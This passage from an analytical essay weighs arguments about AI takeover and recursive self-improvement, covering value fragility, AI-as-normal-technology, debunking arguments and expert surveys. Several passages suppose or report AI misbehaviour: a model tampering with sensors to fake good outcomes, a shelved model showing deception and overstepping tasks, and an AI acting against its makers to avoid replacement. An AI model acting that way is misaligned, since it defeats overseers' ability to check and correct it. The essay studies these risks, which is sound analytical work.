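Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile. If a designer forgot to include boredom, for example, the AI's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace thinks this is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down values from memory, as a child drawing a face may leave out the nose. Image generators learn faces from examples and almost never leave out noses. If AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, its values might be no further from one person's than another person's are.

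Small errors of that kind really would be harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and suppose that the AI's own scoring is never wrong by more than ε (epsilon), for any outcome at all. Then:

U(the outcome the AI chooses) ≥ U(the best available outcome) − 2ε

If the AI's score for each outcome is always within ε of that outcome's value to people, it can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so people lose at most 2ε. For example, if outcomes run from 0 to 100 and the scores are always within 2 points, people lose at most 4 points.

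Jenner and Treutlein accept this but expect a different kind of error. An AI's scoring could be nearly perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few. In an example they take from earlier research, an AI tampers with all the sensors that people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. People reward what looks good to them, so training on their approval rewards a convincing fake as much as a good outcome. If the fake is worth 0 and the AI scores it at 100, a system that is good at finding high scores will find the fake, and the result could be terrible even if the average error is tiny.

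The comparison with faces fails at the same point. An image generator produces more examples of something it has seen many times. When a computer instead searches for the image that a face detector rates most face-like, the result isn't a face. An AI that is supposed to outdo people has to search beyond human examples, where errors matter most.

Jenner and Treutlein make the stronger argument in this exchange because they explain why errors that look small could matter so much. But they do not show that the errors will persist until it is too late to correct them. That depends partly on how well developers can shape their models and find faults in them, and two reports from late 2026 offer some evidence on this.

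Anthropic's interpretability team studies what goes on inside the company's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against Grace's hope that a model will learn values as smoothly as it learns faces. But a model whose good behaviour doesn't carry over may just be erratic, helpful in one setting and careless in another. The takeover argument depends on a system that pursues a harmful aim across many settings.

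In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

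OpenAI had a clear commercial incentive to release the model but could not make it behave well enough in time, which is strong evidence that developers have not solved alignment. The case is also evidence that testing can work, because OpenAI caught the fault and gave up the release, although a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test might have passed. Overstepping a task is much less serious than seeking lasting control over humanity, and nothing in the reports suggests that the model could have resisted being shelved.

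### Turning the charge against the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares base their fear of AI takeover on engineers' lack of mastery over AI, which is a problem for critics who attribute that fear to engineers' feeling of mastery. Their book describes modern AI as grown rather than built. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can read those numbers and work out what the system will pursue.

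*If Anyone Builds It* also accuses AI's builders of overconfidence. Its online supplement points out that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, and he gave the figure as reassurance. Even the low end of that range is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit.

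Yudkowsky and Soares think even those odds are too hopeful. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' detailed warnings as negativity, and estimates a 20 per cent chance of running into obstacles, a figure nobody would trust. They say the heads of AI companies cannot give even a mildly detailed plan for solving technical problems researchers have known about for over a decade. They blame this optimism on the planning fallacy (people's tendency to expect their own projects to go more smoothly than such projects usually do) and on a working culture in which researchers casually trade estimates of the chance of doom. Their historical examples include Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe.

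The comparison with bridges is a strong criticism of the companies' conduct, but it doesn't show whether Amodei's estimate is right. The psychological part is open to the same objection as Newport's story about ChatGPT, since an optimist's project can still succeed. The lack of a plan is better evidence, because outsiders can ask for a plan and check whether it addresses the known difficulties.

Some AI builders also deny having the mastery that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to them. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think the technology has no risks, but also that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Someone can hold both views but must then explain why the benefits justify the risk to everyone else, which is a question of ethics more than of overconfidence.

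If AI's inner workings are too poorly understood for anyone to tell what goals training will produce, nobody can be certain that those goals will be lethal either. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a system whose goals nobody chose will almost certainly have bad ones. But training draws on an enormous record of human writing and then rewards behaviour that people like. Even if it does this unreliably, the resulting goals need not resemble a random selection from all possible goals.

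Grace's outline also shows how much certainty the book's title requires. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion by this route, a person would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each of the three premises, given the ones before it. Takeover might also happen some other way, so doubts about this argument do not put an upper limit on the risk. Grace concluded that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI makes alignment failures more credible than they were when she wrote, but the whole argument is still far from certain.

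### What cleverness can do on its own

The overconfidence explanation counts more against the premise that AI could overpower people. Someone who has watched intelligence solve many problems on a screen may expect it to deal just as easily with armies, supply chains and parliaments. Cantrill's engineers had good reason to doubt that after spending weeks on a processor that would not start.

Grace disputes the same premise by arguing that much of human power comes from society rather than individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of other people's accumulated discoveries and the markets, banks and communications that let him use them. Grace therefore does not expect a system slightly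 cleverer than a person to produce new weapons by itself, because societies produce them through large organisations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

Grace finds little evidence that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest advantage. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems might have none of them. For example, a system can't save money if its wages go to its owner.

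Grace's argument works best against a single system not far above human level. Jenner and Treutlein reply that developers will keep building more capable systems, and that these will eventually be able to overpower humanity. Grace grants much of this. She expects AI to be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating, and she accepts that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. The strength of the research loop matters because it affects how quickly AI's combined ability grows and how long people have to adjust.

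But "at some point" is only persuasive if people's defences don't improve, and by then people will have better defences and other AI systems to help them. Whether those defences keep up with more capable AI depends heavily on whether the defending systems are trustworthy. Copies of one model might fail in the same way at the same moment, or cooperate with the systems they are supposed to be watching.

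Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and they can do things no individual can, so by the same reasoning they should already have taken over. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a corporation contains only a small part of humanity, coordinates it imperfectly, and has no clear way to outgrow the rest. AI systems might not have these limits. That is a good reason to treat AI differently, but it means the argument depends on AI systems becoming very numerous and working together better than people do, as well as on their intelligence and bad goals.

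### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to the takeover story. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this must lead to a loss of human control.

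Narayanan and Kapoor split the path to disaster into two steps. First, capable AI systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. Then people lose control of those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step, by keeping systems from gaining that much power. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on this and hope alignment will at least make powerful systems friendly.

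They therefore think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to measure. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues more broadly that the words people use for these systems misdirect public concern.

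Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading precedent, because speed of calculation helps less in most real tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits everyone's accuracy. If they are right about persuasion, an AI could not simply talk its way past the people guarding a laboratory or a power station. They note that experiments on AI persuasion usually require very little of participants. In one set of tests, participants only had to state a belief or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity.

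They also rely on organisations trusting a system with important work only after it has proved itself at unimportant work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose safeguards that do not depend on the AI having good values. People can audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They can also give it access only to what its task requires, a cybersecurity principle called "least privilege". Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to do much of this out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and want regulators to ensure the rest is done.

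This is a serious answer to the takeover argument, which can make the future sound like a single contest of intelligence between AI and humanity. In practice an AI would have to get past many people and many barriers, including physical ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. They are discussing human attackers, but an AI would need the same things, or people willing to supply them.

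The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the idea that good behaviour in small matters earns trust in large ones, since a deceptive system would behave well until it had power. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and note that defenders can look inside a system and use other AI to catch it. OpenAI did catch deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. But if alignment training often works only in narrow contexts, as Anthropic's team found, even honest behaviour in minor work is limited evidence of how a system will act when it runs something important.

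Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge limits to their trust in markets. Unsafe self-driving cars badly hurt the companies that made them, because everyone could see who was at fault. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years, because the harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. AI that misleads its users could be more like social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because so much about it is secret. That is understandable, but military rivalry is one of the strongest incentives to hand over control too early.

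Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI that breaks into systems instead of waiting for permission to use them. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that attackers can skip the process of organisational adoption. A rogue AI could skip it too. Against attackers, they propose resilience, which means making hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to damage and quicker to recover. They admit that governments have underinvested in resilience and that the United States federal government is not known for doing this work well.

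Institutions also have to find out when something goes wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies could leave serious incidents unreported unless regulators interpret the European Union's rules according to their purpose. So the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are feasible, but many still have to be built.

### What self-improvement would change

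The original essay barely discusses RSI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they left it out because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A better design does not give a program permission to run a hospital, or make a factory finish sooner. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if RSI is achieved.

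In a Substack note in September 2026, Narayanan wrote that he expects AI to take over any research task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people with the work in between. That would make people a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it gives them regular chances to see what the systems are doing. He worries that this balance could break under "full RSI", a closed loop with no people in it, and he considers the closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. This is a considerable concession, because external limits may slow an AI down, but people can use that time only if they still understand what is going on.

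The longest reply to the original essay came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and he thinks the resulting systems would make any current list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. He also objects to the prediction about forecasting. Humans evolved on the African savanna, where nobody needed to forecast as well as possible, so he thinks it would be odd if they had happened to reach the limit of forecasting ability.

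Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has missed their point, since they never meant unaided human brains. Forecasters improve as they get better data, training and tools, and some of those tools will be AI. This answers Alexander's objection, but people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone only if their AI is honest with them. A general who relies on an AI adviser can't keep AI in check if that adviser has bad goals. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and nobody knows how many other activities will become like chess in this respect.

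Other critics accept part of the essay. Thompson (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026) finds that the essay's account of the economy fits the evidence so far, but notes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses. The Substack writer oliviahelens (*AI is Not Normal Technology*) objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Both are right that history is an uncertain guide to a technology that might redesign itself, but neither shows that such a technology would escape control.

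Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than proponents expect, not that its direction will be different. Speed matters for takeover because slower progress gives people more time to prevent it, but this helps only if they use that time. Slow progress could also make people dependent on AI systems so gradually that they never notice a moment to stop.

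### Would an AI build its own rival?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, suggests that the alignment problem might prevent RSI. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a much more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reason it would threaten people. The builder could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. An AI able to design such a successor should also be able to see this danger, so it would have good reason to refuse unless it had solved alignment.

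If Salib's argument is right, it offers some comfort. Only a system with lasting goals of its own has anything to lose from an intelligence explosion, so the systems that people have most reason to fear would be the most reluctant to start one. But a system without such goals, such as one of Grace's weak pseudo-agents, would not object to designing the next model when asked, and that model might have lasting goals.

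A system with goals might also find improvements that don't change those goals, such as running more copies of itself, getting faster chips or using better tools. It might find alignment easier than people do, because it could test exact copies of itself as often as it needed. If Lermen is right, Salib's worry would not apply to an AI that understood its own workings well enough to rewrite itself.

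Human behaviour is the best available test of Salib's argument, and it counts against it. People are in the position he describes, and some who run AI companies say openly that what they are building could be catastrophic. They build it anyway, partly because each expects that somebody else will if they don't. An AI might reason the same way. If it expected its developer to train a successor with or without its help, refusing would achieve little, and helping might give it some influence over the successor's goals. The developer could also respond to a refusal by retraining the AI or giving the work to another model.

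AI systems might coordinate better than rival companies do, and a group of them might jointly refuse to work on self-improvement. People could find it hard to tell such a refusal from the early stages of a takeover. A system that wants to preserve its goals and expects its makers to replace it within months also has a motive to move against them before then, even if it is not sure of winning. Salib's argument gives some reason to expect such a system to do less self-improvement, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the system to leave people in control.

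## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Critics sometimes say that people believe in RSI or AI takeover only because writing software makes engineers feel all-powerful. An explanation of this kind may be true, but it threatens a belief only if the cause it names is a poor guide to the truth. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) gives the example of his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

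### The form of the argument

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane sets out the basic structure of a debunking argument:

1. Causal premise: a person believes a claim because of some process.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The simplest case of a belief whose origin counts against it is one chosen by flipping a coin. Kahane gives a more realistic example, a doting mother who thinks everything her son does is admirable and would think the same if he did the opposite. Korman notes in *Debunking arguments* that philosophers have used the origins of beliefs to challenge them in debates about morality, free will, mathematics, religion and much else.

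The conclusion of a debunking argument is about the believer and leaves open whether the claim is true. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from an agonising skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, workers may still be alienated. Inferring that a claim is false from how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. Debunking a belief does not justify the opposite belief either, since that may have an equally bad origin.

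The epistemic premise of the overconfidence explanation is the easier one to defend. Weizenbaum described programmers' feeling of mastery in the 1970s, when programs could do little to design better programs. The feeling evidently arises whether or not AI research is about to accelerate, so a belief in recursive self-improvement that rested on that feeling alone would be unjustified.

The causal premise is much harder to establish. Kahane requires the off-track process to leave no room for a process that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that casts no doubt on his belief in relativity. Likewise, a programmer might take an interest in RSI because the idea is thrilling, but believe in it because of the data on AI research. The debunking argument works only if the data make no real difference to the belief. That can happen,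 because people choose arguments that support what they already want to believe. Kahane counts such rationalisations as products of the off-track process, though one of them may happen to be a good argument.

Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people run out of reasons and fall back on intuition. He has ethics in mind, but the case for RSI also relies on intuition in places. Epoch AI's records of progress in computer vision are evidence regardless of anyone's motives, but Forethought's guess at how far software could improve before it hits its limits relies on intuition, as does any estimate of how likely training is to produce murderous goals. If those judgements came from a feeling of mastery or dread, they would have little other support.

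### What debunking does to a probability

Suppose you think a claim about AI has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and then you learn that the experts believe it. How much that should change your estimate depends on how often they would believe the claim if it were false.

Suppose 20 out of 100 claims of this sort are true, and the experts accept 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. They then accept 18 true claims and 24 false ones. So 18 of the 42 claims they accept are true, and their acceptance raises the probability that a claim is true from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

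| The experts | Chance they assent if the claim is true | Chance they assent if it is false | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good judges | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43 per cent |
| Partly biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27 per cent |
| Would assent either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 per cent |
| Worse than useless | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8 per cent |

A complete debunking puts the experts in the third row, where their opinion is no evidence either way and your estimate returns to 20 per cent. The genetic fallacy amounts to putting them in the fourth row, where their belief is evidence that the claim is false. To justify that, a critic would have to show that engineers are more likely to believe in RSI if it is not coming than if it is, and nobody has suggested why they would be. Most real biases probably belong in the second row, where the testimony still supports the claim, but less strongly than it seemed to.

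Independent arguments survive all this. Suppose a measurement from an AI laboratory is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. On its own, it raises 20 per cent to 33. Together with the testimony of good judges, it gives 60 per cent. Someone who then learns that the experts would have assented anyway should drop back to 33 per cent, not to 20. (This assumes that they can assess the measurement without taking the same experts' word for it.)

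The number of experts who hold a view can mislead even if none of them is biased. A second good judge who reached the same view independently would raise the 43 per cent to 69, but one who picked it up from the first would add nothing. Colleagues at one company who discuss RSI with each other are somewhere in between, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent opinions would.

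The same person can also belong in different rows for different claims. Someone who trains models sees how long experiments take, which is relevant to recursive self-improvement. That work gives them no special knowledge of how armies or governments would respond to a hostile AI, so their opinion on takeover may deserve less weight even if nobody has debunked it.

### What would establish the causal premise

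In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks when people have good reason to call an opponent biased. He borrows a case from David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the reverse, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he is also a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouritism, it is much less clear that you can.

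A critic who points to something that biases people also needs evidence that it tends to distort judgements of this kind, that it applies to the person in question, and that nothing in the person's background counteracts it. Ballantyne adds that the critic must have looked properly for counteracting factors, which people rarely do with opponents.

Programming may have given a researcher an inflated sense of what people can build, but ten years of training large models, with enough failed runs, may have corrected it. A critic who attributes the researcher's belief to programming also has to show that this inflated sense persisted.

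Ballantyne rejects inferring that opponents are biased from the assumption that they are wrong, because this would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more. A critic reasons this way when they argue that RSI is impossible, that its believers are clever and well informed, and that only bias can explain their mistake. This reasoning is also useless as an argument against RSI, since it starts by assuming that RSI is impossible.

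Some evidence would come from comparing people who know equally much about AI but differ in how much control they feel over technology, to see whether the feeling predicts belief in RSI. Stronger evidence would come from changing the feeling in an experiment to see whether the belief changes too, or from checking whether believers revise their forecasts when AI progress speeds up or stalls. Weizenbaum, Newport and Ng offer no study of this kind.

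### Two illusions, and whether engineers have more of them

Psychologists have shown that people overestimate both their control and their understanding. Ellen Langer published the classic experiments on the illusion of control in 1975. In one, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their own ticket, and the seller handed one to the others. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another, people bet more on drawing the higher card against a nervous, awkward opponent than against a confident one. Langer proposed that people treat chance as skill when the situation has features common in games of skill, such as choice or competition.

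Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people, mostly students, to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out step by step how each device worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell for devices but hardly at all for film plots or procedures, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the drop. People seem to mistake a rough picture of a mechanism for an understanding of how it works.

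These experiments establish that the two illusions are common, but not that they are more common among engineers. This is a problem for critics who want to use them, because an illusion that nearly everyone has cannot explain why only some people believe in RSI, unless engineers have it more strongly or apply it to different things. Software developers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work, which is more direct evidence about programmers, but misjudging a week's output is quite different from believing in an intelligence explosion.

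Like Weizenbaum's feeling of mastery, Langer's illusion of control is a poor explanation for the fear of takeover, because people who overestimate their own influence should expect to keep control of AI.

The illusion of explanatory depth fits RSI better. "A machine that designs machines will design a better one" is easy to picture but leaves out nearly everything that happens in a laboratory. Anyone who believes in RSI because of that sentence may be overestimating how well they understand it, as the students did before they tried to explain how a toilet works. Writing out the steps can correct this. Davidson and Houlden did so, and their forecast depends on explicit guesses that other people can challenge one at a time. The exercise would be just as useful for someone who is sure that people could always switch off a dangerous system.

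### Who holds these beliefs

If engineering produces the beliefs, engineers should hold them more often than other people who know as much about AI. Several recent studies give some idea of whether they do.

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the people he approached had written papers for NeurIPS, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 16 per cent worked in industry.

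Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can simply turn off a system that behaves badly. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table gives average agreement with four of Field's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

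| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The first three statements bear on takeover, and on two of them people in industry were the least worried group. People in the "agent" cluster were less likely to have engineering jobs, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. If building software made people fear takeover, one would expect the opposite. The results seem to fit Cantrill's complaint better, that the fearful have done too little engineering. The fourth statement comes closest to RSI, and industry was also the most doubtful group on that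 one, by a small margin.

However, the groups are tiny. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven of them, and the averages for industry fit a group of fourteen. One or two different replies could reverse the smaller gaps. Also, people who join an AI safety fellowship were presumably worried about AI before they applied.

Field's most striking result is that 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the argument for takeover. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that clearer teaching of the concepts should come first. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject,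 and a critic could say that the vocabulary comes from the same subculture that spreads the belief. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is correct. It does show that many experts who dismiss the argument for takeover have not considered and rejected it, so their dissent is weaker evidence than their expertise suggests.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports newer and more detailed interviews about RSI, held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Current staff at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating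 AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of having new ideas or telling good ideas from bad ones.

Overconfidence from programming can't explain most of this difference, even though the people closest to the engineering are the most convinced, because the academics write code too. Many of them work on AI that writes programs or does research, so if programming inflates a person's sense of power, it has presumably inflated theirs. The interviews suggest several other explanations.

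Several things could explain why company staff take recursive improvement more seriously than academics do. One is evidence. A former laboratory researcher said staff had watched progress at first hand and had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Another is selection, because "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. A third is financial incentive, since the companies have to impress investors. A fourth is social pressure. Company staff said their leaders encourage talk of recursive improvement, whereas a doctoral student said that raising it at a university risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot".

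Only the first of these tracks the truth, and we can't tell from the interviews how much of the gap it explains. Selection could explain much of it. Kahane retells an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience. Almost all philosophers agree that it refutes the view that pleasure is the only good. Many undergraduates are not convinced, but few of those become philosophers, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. An AI company that attracted believers would likewise be full of them even if working there never changed anyone's mind. To find out how much selection matters, someone would have to ask the same people before they joined and again some years later.

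A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications. Of the study's findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the overconfidence explanation. European participants described similar doubts. If building AI led people to believe in an intelligence explosion, it should do so in Beijing as well as in San Francisco. A local culture would explain the difference better. But this is hearsay from a few people, and the study has other limits. The researchers invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through the researchers' own contacts. They also used Claude to sort the participants' positions into categories.

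Larger surveys cover catastrophe, so they bear more on takeover than on RSI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. People who attend an event on existential risk are hardly typical, and the two surveys were more than two years apart. Still, people clearly do not need a career in AI to have this fear.

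People also choose whether to answer surveys. Grace and her colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied, about 14 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were asked from the doomers' point of view. If others declined for the same reason, the replies overstate the field's fears. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers more broadly what worried them, and existential risk was not their main concern, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That is compatible with a median of 5 per cent, since a person can take a small chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about fraud or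 misinformation.

None of these surveys compares programmers with chip designers or factory managers who know as much about AI, so the strongest version of the overconfidence explanation remains untested. They do suggest that belief in RSI is strongest inside a few companies, for reasons that may have little to do with engineering, and that engineers are not especially likely to fear takeover.

### Beliefs about history

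Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, look elsewhere for the source of the disagreement. Their *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) compares the writings of "transformationalists", who largely assume that AI could soon match people across many tasks and remake society, with those of sceptics. They find three disagreements that technical knowledge does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. They leave aside whether the outcome would be good or bad, so the study concerns RSI and its effects more than takeover.

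The history of these arguments gives the overconfidence explanation one very good example of confidence without explanatory depth. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was inevitable. He added that nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead to it, and that this was "not important".

But they also found the same habit of mind in the American historian Henry Adams, who was not an engineer. Adams worked out how fast coal output was doubling, extended the curve to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He shared Vinge's faith in exponential curves, which a person can pick up from history or economics as easily as from software.

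Fisher and Severini go too far when they call the dispute subjective and philosophical rather than material. The returns to research and the substitutability of compute and labour are questions of fact, even if the data are poor. Their description better fits the older literature, as well as people on either side who have a firm view about AI but no view about those quantities.

### The same test for sceptics

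Sceptics have motives too. A scientist may not want to believe that a machine could soon do work that took them twenty years to learn. Most people would like their children to grow up in a world like the present one. Someone who despises the AI companies has a motive to reject whatever they announce. None of these motives depends on whether AI research can accelerate or whether AI could take control, so all of them are off track in Kahane's sense.

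The evidence that such motives influence skeptics is about as weak as the evidence that they influence believers. A professor told Field and colleagues that in universities, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". One researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, but that researcher works for an AI company and was describing other people. Academics may also be skeptical because they remember decades of failed predictions about AI, and skepticism formed that way is at least partly a response to evidence.

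The same arithmetic applies to dissent. If experts reject 70 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones, their rejection lowers a 20 per cent probability to about 3 per cent. If pride or distaste would have led them to reject the claim whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 20 per cent. Debunking the sceptics therefore reverses the drop their rejection caused in the probability of RSI, but it supplies no evidence that RSI will happen. Someone who debunks both sides is left with the arguments and their prior probability.

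On takeover, the charge of overconfidence arguably applies better to sceptics than to believers. In Field's survey, 35 per cent of the experts agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. A developer who has stopped many programs by pressing a key might expect the same of a system that runs in several countries and has reasons to stay on. The sense of command that Weizenbaum described would then make the developer less worried about takeover. It would be unfair to assume that the experts agreed for this reason, since some may have been thinking of the systems they work with now, which people can turn off.

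Both sides find this sort of explanation easier to apply to their opponents. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls those who fear AI naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, and the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace enthusiasm for AI to an authoritarian and eugenic ideology. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal biases. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than students who supported it did. Ballantyne compares a person who has learned about the blind spot to a pilot at high altitude who knows that thin air can impair judgement unnoticed. The pilot needs an oxygen gauge, because a rechecked fuel calculation will seem fine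 whether or not the pilot's judgement is impaired.

People have few good ways to gauge their own bias. Arguing the other side's case to oneself sometimes helps, but it can backfire and leave people more certain than before. Ballantyne also suggests recusal, as when an editor with a personal interest in a decision lets someone else make it. Recusal is difficult here because few people both understand AI research well and have nothing to gain or lose from it. Outsiders who have to choose whom to believe can at least give more weight to claims that the speaker had a motive to deny, such as an AI company's report that its own model failed a safety test, or a sceptic's admission that progress has been faster than expected.

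## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside the companies doing it. For years outsiders had little evidence beyond what those companies chose to publish. They learned more in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. The assessment is relevant to recursive self-improvement but provides little evidence about whether AI systems would try to take control.

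### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

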